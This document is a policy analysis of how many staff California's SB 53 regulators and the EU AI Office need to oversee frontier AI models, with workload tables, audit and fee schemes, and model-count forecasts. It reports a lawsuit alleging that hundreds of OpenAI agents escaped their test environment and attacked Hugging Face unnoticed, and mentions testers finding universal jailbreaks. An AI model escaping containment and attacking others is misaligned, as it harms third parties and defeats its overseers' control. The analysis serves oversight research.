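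The first public accusation of an SB 53 violation came from a watchdog group, which alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it was complying. The Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. OpenAI said in its framework, published in May, that it would rate each new model from one to three in four areas: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these ratings, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI instead assessed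 the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no loss-of-control category.

OpenAI said it was confident it complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit specific legal requirements. That answer is weak if the newer document promises ratings that OpenAI has not published, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework. OpenAI could better argue that it did the ratings but did not have to publish them in that form. If a court imposed the maximum penalty for each of three violations, OpenAI would owe $3 million, about as much as the state plans to spend on SB 53 this year.

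Bonta's office has moved faster on the Hugging Face hack. It opened a formal investigation in September, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. At the end of that month, it served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) said the office was also monitoring more broadly whether the AI industry complies with California law. Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) reported on 30 September that Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

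Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped the test environment, and that the company learned of the attack only from Hugging Face.

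The front page of Bonta's complaint against OpenAI cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 may still play a part, because an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another law. But Bonta had good reasons not to depend on it. The hack may not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53, which offers only limited penalties, whereas the lawsuit also asks the court to order changes at the company.

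The case shows that California can act quickly with few specialists. The state sued about four months after the hack was publicly disclosed, while the European Commission had not opened a formal investigation by early December. But the subpoena and the lawsuit both relied on general powers that the Attorney General had before SB 53, and both followed an incident that was already in the news.

### Whether a disclosure law needs many staff

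SB 53 relies on disclosure and sets no safety standards of its own. The California Legislature's analysis called this "a very light-touch approach". On this view, the state needs few staff because it does not approve models or inspect laboratories. Journalists, researchers and rival companies can read the published frameworks at no cost to the state, and employees can report what outsiders can't see. The Senate's floor analysis described whistleblowers as often "the last line of defense" when a company puts growth or profit before public welfare.

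For its September complaint, for example, the Midas Project compared OpenAI's framework with the reports OpenAI published for its models and noticed that the ratings were missing. It needed no access to the models and no legal powers to do this. A DOJ lawyer could check the main claim in an afternoon.

But the Midas Project could only compare one document with another. If OpenAI had published a loss-of-control rating, readers could not have known whether it was right. They also can't check a company's statements about its security. Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that its tests ran under strict control and constant oversight. Outsiders had little chance of disproving that before the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI says that even it did not know its agents had escaped.

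The public also cannot check the summaries of internal-use risk, because they are confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made the underlying assessments public, but the September amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries to Cal OES. There is a good case for secrecy, and industry groups warned that even the summaries could help criminals or foreign governments if Cal OES did not protect them well. But it means that only the staff in two Cal OES posts would read the summaries. They must also handle incident reports, and SB 53 gives them no power to test a model or demand the full assessment.

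Whistleblowers can fill some of this gap, but DOJ staff still have to investigate their reports. The September amendments removed contractors from the law's whistleblower protections, which could matter if companies use contractors to test their models or secure their systems.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers, starting in 2030, to hire independent auditors every year to check whether they were following their own safety plans. The auditors would have sent summaries to the Attorney General. Because the companies would have paid for the audits, the state could have gained much more verification without hiring many people. The September amendments dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

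Anthropic said in a letter supporting the bill that SB 53 put the principle of "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure. That seems right for claims that outsiders can check against public evidence, such as whether a company published a report before releasing a model. But the state mostly has to trust a developer's claims about what happens inside the company until a whistleblower comes forward or something goes wrong.

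### What a dedicated regulator might cost

A proposed ballot initiative gives a rough idea of what more oversight would cost. It would create a California AI Safety Commission, whose seven members would have expertise in areas such as AI safety, economics or corporate governance. The commission would register frontier AI companies every year, review their plans for preventing harm and decide whether to certify them. It could also investigate and audit companies, issue emergency orders and, in limited circumstances, delay an expansion of a system's capabilities.

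The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) estimated that the commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year. The office, which advises the Legislature on budgets, said the figure depended on unknowns such as how many companies the commission would regulate. At $20 million a year, the commission would cost about six times as much as the state's staff positions for SB 53.

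Only part of that extra money would pay for closer checks on catastrophic risk, because the commission would also deal with job losses from AI. Its definition of a frontier company includes valuation and capital raised, so it could cover well-funded start-ups whose revenue puts them in SB 53's lower tier.

The companies would pay for the commission through registration fees and a yearly charge of up to 0.5 percent of their revenue from California. One company with $4 billion in California revenue could owe $20 million a year, enough to cover the low end of the estimate. SB 53's posts, by contrast, depend on the state's General Fund, which also has to pay for schools, health care and prisons.

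## How much staff time the covered models and developers need

The AI Office's safety unit probably has enough people to read the documents on every systemic-risk model, but too few to test every new one thoroughly. On the assumptions below, its 40 or so staff could cover more than 300 models a year if they only read the documents, but only about six if they also ran tests. The staff in California's ten posts at Cal OES and the DOJ should be able to keep up with the reading, and SB 53 gives them no power to test models.

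### Ratios of staff to models and developers

The simplest measure is staff per model. The AI Safety unit had about 40 people in September 2026, and Epoch counted 33 models above the EU threshold in mid-2025, or about 1.2 people per model. Other ways of counting give very different answers. In the table below, 55 is Epoch's count plus the 22 models it could not rule out.

| Staff counted | Per model (33 models) | Per model (55 models) | Per developer (12 developers) |
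|---|---|---|---|
| 36 in AI Safety, July 2026 (Stan) | 1.1 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| 40 in AI Safety, September 2026 (Uuk) | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 71 in the two enforcement units, July 2026 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| 140 in the whole office, June 2026 (Pisonero Hernández) | 4.2 | 2.5 | 11.7 |

The highest ratio of staff to models is more than six times the lowest. It is the least useful ratio, because about half of the 140 people included in it do not enforce the AI Act.

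The staff figures are also from 2026, while the model count is from 2025. Companies have released more large models since that count, so the true ratios of staff to models are probably lower. But most of the 33 models have until August 2027 to comply, so the office cannot yet enforce the rules for those models.

California's ratios use posts budgeted for 2026-27, which the agencies may not have filled. The figure of 30 models is Epoch's projection for the start of 2027. The developer columns use a firm minimum of three developers, a best estimate of five and an upper figure of eight.

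| Posts for SB 53 | Per model (30 models) | Per developer (3) | Per developer (5) | Per developer (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES, 2 | 0.07 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Cal OES and DOJ, 10 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| With the Department of Technology, 11 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

California has two staff per developer and the EU has 3.3, a smaller gap than in total staff. But most of the EU safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, and most of California's probably do not. The ratios don't account for this difference or show how long the work takes.

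### A workload calculation

A better comparison sets the working days a regulator has against the working days its cases need:

capacity = staff × working days per person × share of time spent on cases

load = (models × days per model) + (developers × days per developer) + (incidents × days per incident)

Here "models" means those that staff must review in a given year, usually because they are new. "Days per developer" covers work that does not depend on the number of models, such as reading a company's safety framework or checking its security. The regulator has just enough staff when load equals capacity.

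In the light case, staff only read what companies send them. In the heavy case, they also test each model, compare companies' answers with internal records and investigate incidents. The inputs for the AI Office are below.

| Input | Light case | Heavy case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 40 | 40 | AI Safety unit, September 2026 |
| Working days per person | 200 | 200 | Assumption |
| Share of time spent on cases | 50% | 50% | Assumption |
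| Days per model | 10 | 300 | Assumption; heavy figure based loosely on UK testing |
| Developers | 12 | 12 | Working estimate for December 2026 |
| Days per developer | 20 | 100 | Assumption |
| Incidents per year | 20 | 20 | Assumption, from five cases made public between July and September 2026 |
| Days per incident | 5 | 50 | Assumption |

The 50 percent share leaves time for management, training, recruitment and the office's other tasks. The European Commission says those other tasks include supporting the Act's governance bodies in the member states.

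### How long a test takes

Nobody appears to have published how many working days an outside evaluation of a frontier model takes. The best evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models but does not regulate them. In August 2025 it had around 250 employees, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. The institute itself now lists more than 100 technical staff. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the whole institute at roughly 100 people in May, but that figure probably covers only the technical staff.

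The UK's AI Security Institute tested more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of the institute's 2025 review. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* confirms the two years of testing but not the number of systems.

If 90 technical staff had spent both years only on tests, they would have worked 36,000 days, or 1,200 for each of 30 systems. That is too high, because the institute was still growing for much of the period and also does general research. The heavy case uses 300 days per system, based on guesses that the institute averaged 45 technical staff and that they spent half their time on tests.

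Testing each model may be taking more effort. Computer Weekly reported that the institute's testers once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's safety rules. Several model generations later, they needed several hours. The institute also warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", because a test with a small computing budget can understate what a model can do in a cyberattack (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)).

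Still, several hours is a tiny part of 300 days. Much of the testing work probably goes into designing the tests, and a team can reuse many of them on the next model. An office with a mature set of tests might need only 50 days per model, although it would have to keep replacing tests that had become too easy.

Staff time is only part of the cost. The UK institute has £66 million a year, well above the €46.5 million usually cited for the whole AI Office. It also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities.

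### Results for the AI Office

The safety unit's capacity is 40 × 200 × 0.5, or 4,000 working days a year.

In the light case, developers and incidents take 340 days, which leaves enough time to read the documents on 366 models. Reading the documents on all 33 models on Epoch's list would bring the total to 670 days, a sixth of the unit's capacity. If each model's documents took 50 days to read, the unit could still cover 73 models.

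In the heavy case, developers and incidents take 2,200 days, more than half of capacity. The remaining 1,800 days are enough for six model tests.

The 33 models came out over a little more than two years, or about 15 a year. Testing 15 models a year would bring the heavy load to 6,700 days and require 67 staff. With 40 staff, the unit would have to finish each test in 120 days or less. Tests could be that short, so the shortage is likely but not certain.

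The office's workload will be uneven because the grace period for older models ends in August 2027. If all 33 were still in use, testing them within a year would take 121 staff, not counting those needed for newer models. But companies will have retired some of the older models by then, and the office could test only the most capable.

The Commission's rule that several releases can count as one model may not save much staff time. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o might legally count as one model, but testers could not assume that results for GPT-4o still held after the extra training that produced o1.

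The next table changes one input at a time and gives the number of models at which each case breaks even, rounded down.

| Change | Light case | Heavy case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 366 | 6 |
| 71 staff instead of 40 | 676 | 16 |
| 80% of time on cases instead of 50% | 606 | 14 |
| 25% of time on cases | 166 | 0 |
| 24 developers instead of 12 | 342 | 2 |
| One incident report a day | 193 | 0 |
| 50 days per model in the heavy case | 366 | 36 |
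| 1,200 days per model in the heavy case | 366 | 1 |

The row for 71 staff is optimistic because it assumes that lawyers in the Regulation and Compliance unit can test models and that the rest of the AI Act gives them no more work than it gives the safety unit. A broader reporting duty could lead to an incident report every day, which would use up the whole capacity in the heavy case. The office could not spend 50 days on each report, so it would have to sort them and investigate only a few.

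Formal investigations would take additional staff time. If the Commission opened cases against OpenAI and Anthropic and assigned five people full time to each, the two cases would take 2,000 working days a year. Many of those people would be lawyers from the other enforcement unit, but any engineers would come mainly from the safety unit.

The light case also leaves out the smaller general-purpose models. The August requests for information went to more than 30 companies, and Mätzler comments that they were more complicated than the title "simple" suggests. At 20 staff days per company, 30 companies would take 600 staff days a year, which seems manageable. Most of that work would probably fall to Regulation and Compliance.

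So the AI Office can read everything companies send it, but it mostly learns what they say about themselves. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a paper on the political economy of AI rules, distinguishes how much a provider lets others audit from a regulator's independent capacity. It argues that more documentation does not necessarily amount to independent verification when the provider controls the process. A company could send the office a clear and complete account of a badly designed test, and a reader might not notice the flaws.

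### Results for California

SB 53's posts are earmarked for one law, so it seems fair to assume that these staff spend a higher share of their time, 80 percent, on cases. That gives Cal OES 320 working days a year from its two posts, and Cal OES and the DOJ 1,600 combined. The calculation below assumes five large developers, the same number of days per task as for the AI Office, and five critical safety incidents a year, because the definition is narrow.

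In the light case, Cal OES alone would have enough staff for up to 19 models a year, and the two agencies together would have enough for 147. Epoch projects 30 models by early 2027, or about 15 a year since the first one appeared in February 2025. At that rate, all the reading would take 275 days, which two people at Cal OES could just about manage, though illness or a vacancy would halve the team. SB 53 doesn't require them to read the published documents, and it doesn't assign that job to anyone else.

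If California had the power to test models, its ten posts would provide just enough staff time to test two models a year in the heavy case. This overstates the state's capacity, since few if any of the people in those posts would know how to test a model.

This calculation doesn't account well for lawsuits. If the eight lawyers named with Bonta in the complaint against OpenAI each spent half their time on the case, they would use 800 working days a year, half the capacity that the SB 53 posts provide. Much of that time would have to come from the DOJ's other work.

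### Pour Demain's recommendation of 160 staff

The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. According to Christoph, it found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. Christoph does not explain how Pour Demain arrived at 160, but the workload calculation shows which assumptions would justify that number.

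With 160 staff, the office would have 16,000 working days a year for cases. That would be enough for more than 1,500 models in the light case, so reading alone could not justify 160 staff.

In the heavy case, 160 staff could test 46 models a year if there were still 12 developers and 20 incidents. If everything instead doubled by 2030, to 30 new models, 24 developers and 40 incidents a year, the work would take 13,400 days and require 134 staff. Pour Demain's figure of 160 would then be about right, because it also covers supervision of smaller general-purpose models.

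But if the office learned to test a model in 50 days, the same doubled load would need only 59 people, fewer than the 71 now in the two enforcement units. The recommendation depends mostly on whether the office will test every new model and how long each test will take. The recommended target is sensible if the office plans to check companies' claims itself, but much too high if it will mainly read reports.

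Voss's earlier call for more than 200 staff covered the whole AI Act and had a deadline of 2025, so it is not an estimate of the same thing.

### Whether headcount is the right measure

One could object that staff numbers matter less than skill, access to models and political will. Ten excellent engineers with full access to a model may learn more than 50 officials without it, and neither group will achieve much if their political leaders don't want to confront large American companies.

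Some evidence supports this. The UK institute gets access to leading models before release, although no law requires companies to give it. The Star reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. California had very few AI specialists when it sued OpenAI.

The EU's experience with the Digital Services Act also suggests that a regulator's willingness to act matters. Duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, followed later by TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph thinks they made platforms take the law more seriously. Christoph also points out that the team behind those cases was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience with competition law, so the example does not show that a small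 team can do the same.

Expertise, access and political will already affect the calculation. Skilled testers with good access need fewer days per model, and political backing can raise the share of time that staff spend on cases. As a result, the number of models that the same 40 people can cover in the heavy case ranges from zero to 36.

Headcount still limits how many models the safety unit can handle. If all its staff spent every working day on casework, they would have 8,000 working days a year, enough for 19 models in the heavy case. That would cover a year's new models, but nobody would have time to manage the unit, recruit colleagues or design better tests.

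A regulator can hire more people and better people at the same time. Transformer attributes the UK institute's fast growth partly to its freedom to pay more than normal civil service salaries, hire people of nearly any nationality and avoid much of the usual bureaucracy. These freedoms also helped it recruit senior researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The AI Office has less freedom in all three respects. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a paper on how the AI Act applies to AI agents, adds that national authorities in the EU need the same kind of talent, so the office may have to compete with them as well as with companies.

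The objection is much stronger for California, where the law limits oversight more than staff numbers do. Even with 20 more people, Cal OES could not test a model against its developer's wishes.

A bigger budget also can't easily create political will. The Brussels think tank Bruegel has examined whether the Commission should hand enforcement of the AI Act and two other digital laws to an independent agency. It notes that independent EU agencies with strong powers already exist, such as the European Securities and Markets Authority, which directly supervises credit rating agencies. An independent agency might find it easier to open a politically awkward case. But if it only took over the AI Office's 40 safety staff, it would have no more staff time for testing models than the Office has now.

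### Audits by outside firms

Outside auditors could do some of the work that regulators lack the staff for. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the first US state law to require frontier developers to use them. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53. Each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

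The auditor has a right to see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

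This audit checks compliance and does not require anyone to test a model. It covers only one section of the Act, which deals with the framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, false statements and the audit itself. Incident reporting is in a different section, so an auditor would not have to check whether a company had hidden an incident from the state. Some summaries suggest a broader scope. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the Act.

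Such an audit would mainly reduce the days a regulator's staff spend on each developer. If staff could start from the auditor's findings and needed only 30 days instead of 100 in the EU's heavy case, the AI Office would save 840 days a year and could test eight models instead of six. A larger saving would require auditors to test the models too.

Independence is another weakness. Illinois bans auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and it bans payment that depends on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, who may hope to be rehired the following year. If the state had enough experts to repeat a few randomly chosen audits, auditors would have more reason to be strict.

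Qualified auditors may also be hard to find because independent evaluators are scarce. Five large developers would need only a few audit teams, but the developers could outbid a government for the same people.

New York's bill also required audits originally, but legislators removed the requirement before it passed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California dropped its audit requirement in September 2025. The first Illinois audits are more than a year away, so no regulator can rely on them yet.

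The AI Office can also get outside help from its scientific panel. Assuming each of the 60 members gives ten days a year, the panel would add 600 days, enough for two tests in the heavy case. The office would not get all of that time, because the panel must also help national authorities that ask for it (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

### Fees on developers

New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of supervising them. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and charges large frontier developers a share of all the office's direct and indirect costs. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the governor signed the amended law on 27 March, and it takes effect on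 1 January 2027. Illinois starts charging developers on the same day. Its agency estimates the cost of supervision for the year and can recover any shortfall from earlier years.

Both laws divide the cost "pro rata", but neither specifies whether that means equal shares or shares based on something like revenue. Either way, the sums would be small for companies of this size. California spends roughly $3 million a year on SB 53, so if it charged its five large developers equally, each would pay about $600,000 a year.

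The EU could afford many more testers in the same way. The safety unit would need 27 more people to test 15 models a year in the heavy case. The Commission plans on about €101,000 a year for each contract staff member, so the extra staff would cost €2.7 million a year, or around €230,000 for each of 12 providers. Computing costs would be extra and could exceed the staff costs.

Fees would make hiring less dependent on the EU's yearly budget, but they would not change the hiring rules and pay scales, which have held the AI Office back at least as much as a lack of money has. New York and Illinois may have a similar problem if their agencies have to hire AI specialists on ordinary state salaries.

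The two laws could also save California some work. From January 2027, large developers will have to file disclosure statements in both states, and each state must publish a list of the companies that have filed. New York's amended law has the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's, without the additional requirement of more than $100 million in compute costs that Levi and colleagues describe. Cal OES could therefore check the lists for companies that haven't sent it summaries, and ask about them. The lists may have gaps at first, because the daily penalty for not filing is only $1,000.

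## How fast the covered population grows compared with hiring

According to the main available forecast, the number of models above the EU threshold will roughly double between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, and the number above California's will more than triple. The AI Office plans to fill about 40 enforcement posts in 2027. If half of them go to the AI Safety unit, the unit's staff can grow as fast as the number of models for about a year.

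### Why a fixed threshold covers more models each year

Training a model of a given size gets cheaper as chips improve. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from November 2026, chip performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, a training run that cost $30 million in 2025 would cost about $9 million in 2028.

Company spending on training a frontier model has also risen about 3.5-fold a year. Together with cheaper chips, this roughly accounts for the fivefold yearly growth in training compute since 2020. At that pace, the largest training runs grow tenfold about every 17 months, so a threshold that only the leading companies could reach is soon within range of many others.

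The hardware for such runs also keeps growing. The largest data center Epoch AI knew of in November, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, about twice that of the site Epoch attributes to Anthropic and Amazon.

The number of models above a lower compute threshold has already grown quickly. In 2017, two models had been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, the level the European Commission now uses as a rule of thumb for general-purpose models. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) counted 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024, plus another 94 that had probably passed that level.

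### Two forecasts from 2025

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started with the world's total stock of AI compute and divided it among models of different sizes. Their forecast, published in April 2025 with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, has four steps:

1. Project the total compute used for AI. Past training compute had grown 6.3-fold a year, but another forecaster's more detailed analysis gave 3.4-fold. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times as much weight, which produced 4.1-fold.
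2. Set aside a share for training models that companies release: 40 percent in 2025 and 2026, then 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other uses.
3. Divide that share by model size, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Models within a factor of ten of the year's largest receive about 90 percent of it.
4. Fill each size band with randomly drawn models until its compute runs out, then count the models above each threshold. Repeat this 1,000 times with different assumptions.

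For example, suppose companies use 10^27 FLOP in a year to train released models, and the largest run takes a fifth of that, or 2 × 10^26. About 9 × 10^26 then goes to models that each use between 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. If these models average 7.5 × 10^25, there are 12 of them, all above the EU threshold.

Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Above 10^26, they forecast 45 to 148, with a median of 81. Both ranges are 90 percent intervals. The counts are cumulative and worldwide, so they include models that companies have since retired or never offered in the EU.

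When Kumar and Manning ran the model on 2020 to 2023, all the true counts fell within its intervals. This is a fairly weak test, because they had fitted the model to data from those years.

Epoch AI published its own forecast a month later. It first projected the size of each year's largest training run from how much a company invests in hardware, how much computing each dollar buys, and how long the run lasts. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, and the biggest training cluster costs $200 billion by 2030.

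Epoch then projected that the number of notable models released each year would grow by 18 percent annually, and the number of those within a factor of ten of the largest by 11 percent. "Notable" means, for example, highly cited, widely used or very expensive to train. Epoch drew each model's compute from the historical distribution and counted the models above the threshold. It counts versions built on the same training run as one model, much as the Commission's rule does.

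Epoch AI's median projection is about 30 models above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. Even in its conservative scenario, where investment levels off once companies finish the clusters already under construction, the number grows about sixfold in three years, from about 10 by 2027 to 61 by 2030. In its aggressive scenario, the number grows from about 80 to 528 over the same period.

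### Why the forecasts differ

Kumar and Manning forecast 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, while Epoch forecasts over 200 by the end of 2029. Much of the gap comes from the one-year difference in dates.

The forecasts are close for the end of 2026, at 24 and about 30, but a year later they are 47 and 80. One likely reason is that Kumar and Manning work from a fixed budget and assume that the share of compute spent on training falls in 2027, so training compute grows only about threefold that year instead of fourfold. Epoch has no such budget. It checked afterwards whether the world could supply enough power for all its projected training runs, found that it could not in 2030, and lowered its investment figures.

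The two forecasts also express uncertainty differently. Kumar and Manning's interval comes with a probability, while Epoch's scenarios are plausible extremes without one.

The two forecasts both rely on Epoch's database of notable models, so their agreement on 2026 is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data. If the database misses models that companies never announced, both forecasts miss them too.

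### How the forecasts compare with what happened

The forecast for the EU threshold has been accurate as far as it can be checked. Kumar and Manning's median was 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 and 45 at the end of 2025. Interpolating gives about 34 for mid-2025, when Epoch AI counted 33. The median for late 2026 is 77, but there is no comparable count for that date. Bertuzzi's report in April that "tens of models" would soon pass the threshold is consistent with 77, but also with many other figures.

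The forecasts for California's threshold look too high so far. By August 2026, Epoch had estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP for only three models. Even the low end of Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2026 is 12 models, and Epoch's conservative scenario has about 10.

Most of 2026's leading closed models have no estimates, which could explain some of this. To reach 12, the five companies that probably meet California's definition would together need about nine more models above the threshold, or roughly two each, which seems quite likely. Reaching the median of 24 would take about four each instead of two, which is harder to believe.

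Companies also seem to have slowed down after the first very large training runs. Transformer reported that some were no longer gaining enough from scaling up pretraining, and that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. A fair guess is therefore 10 to 20 models above 10^26 in December 2026.

### Growth in developers

Neither forecast covers the number of developers, which Epoch AI listed as a priority for future work. From the end of 2023 to mid-2025, the number of developers grew about fourfold, while the number of models grew about eightfold. At the end of 2023, Kumar and Manning's data had four models above 10^25 FLOP, which seem to have come from three developers: OpenAI, Google and Inflection. By mid-2025, there were 33 models from 12 developers.

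California's count could follow the same path about two years later. GPT-4, the first model above 10^25 FLOP, came out in March 2023, and Grok 3, the first above 10^26, in February 2025. If companies passed 10^26 as quickly as they passed 10^25, there would be about 12 frontier developers by mid-2027, compared with about five now.

That is probably too many, because the higher threshold costs more to reach. A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs ten times as much computing as one of 10^25, and better chips cut the price of computing by only a little more than half in two years. A company passing 10^26 in 2025 therefore had to spend about 4.5 times as much as one passing 10^25 in 2023. The largest companies are also increasing their lead. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the total computing power of AI chips sold each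 quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. If a few companies buy most of the chips, they will train most of the new models above the threshold.

New developers add more to California's workload than to the EU's. If each large developer sends Cal OES an internal-use summary every three months, two people have to handle 20 summaries a year from five developers, or 48 from 12. The main demand on the AI Office is testing, which depends on the number of models.

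More models would still add to California's reading if the state chose to read the published reports. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that about 23 models will pass 10^26 FLOP in 2027. Under the light workload case's assumptions, reading about those models and five developers would take 355 working days, slightly more than the 320 that Cal OES's two posts provide. The DOJ's staff could easily cover the other 35 days.

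### Hiring to 2028

The table below starts from about 40 staff in the AI Safety unit, Uuk's figure for September 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published a staffing target for 2028 or a split of the 2027 posts between units, so the table shows what happens if the safety unit gets none, half or all of the 40 posts. It assumes that the office fills them by the end of 2027, nobody leaves and there are no further posts in 2028.

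| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch AI | AI Safety staff (none / half / all) | Models above 10^25 per employee (none / half / all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 | Not known | Not known |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 30 | 40 | 1.9 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 | 40 / 60 / 80 | 2.9 / 2.0 / 1.5 |
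| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | Not given | 40 / 60 / 80 | 4.1 / 2.8 / 2.1 |

Model counts are medians, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. Epoch's figures are for the start of the following year.

If the safety unit gets none of the new posts, the number of models per employee will double from its 2026 level around October 2028. If it gets half, the ratio will barely change in 2027 and will double around the start of 2030, assuming the number of models keeps growing along the same curve. To hold the ratio steady, the unit would need about 21 more people in 2027 and another 25 in 2028. The current plan could cover the 2027 increase, but the Commission would need a similar round of hiring in 2028.

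These ratios probably overstate the growth in work, because the forecast includes models that companies have retired. The number of new models each year better indicates how many tests the office might want to run. On the median forecast, it rises from 32 in 2026 to 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. In the heavy workload case, 60 staff could test 12 models a year and 80 staff could test 19. Even if the safety unit got every new post, it could test fewer than half of the new models in 2028.

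Reading documents is much less of a problem. The unit's current 40 people could read the documents on 366 models a year, more than the 306 at the top of the 2028 forecast.

### How each law can change its threshold

The European Commission can update the EU threshold without a new law. Article 51, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires it to do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when changes such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make an update necessary. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators, so it does not have to rely on compute alone. Under Article 97, the European Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

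The Commission has been considering a change to the threshold since at least July 2025, when it planned to brief member states at a meeting in September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism.

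The Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital rules, and its November 2025 proposal did not change the threshold. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Apple, Amazon and Google, told Euronews that the Commission had missed a chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold".

The Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for 2026 and gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note from February described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Giving the criteria lower priority could become a problem if the threshold rises, because the Commission would have to use them to designate dangerous models below it. By early December the threshold was still under review, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated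 act.

Rebuttals can also reduce the number of systemic-risk models, but each can remove only one. They should become more common as frontier models advance, because the provider of a model just above 10^25 FLOP can more easily argue that it is far behind the most advanced models. If each decision took 30 working days, 20 rebuttals a year would use 600 days, or 15 percent of the safety unit's current capacity for casework.

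California's process is slower. Only the Legislature can change the definitions, and the Department of Technology does not appear to have published its first recommendations, which are due by 1 January 2027. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that there is "no guarantee the thresholds will keep pace" with AI training techniques. If an amendment were signed in September 2027 and followed SB 53's timetable, it would take effect in January 2028. The number of models above the threshold may have doubled by then.

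### Whether to raise the thresholds

The capacity argument for a higher EU threshold is that a small office should spend its time on the models most likely to be dangerous. If 165 models have strict duties and the office can test only 12 of them a year, many providers may reasonably expect nobody to check their claims. The table shows roughly how many new models Kumar and Manning's medians imply at different thresholds.

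| Threshold | New models in 2027 | New models in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 40 | 48 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 23 | 34 |
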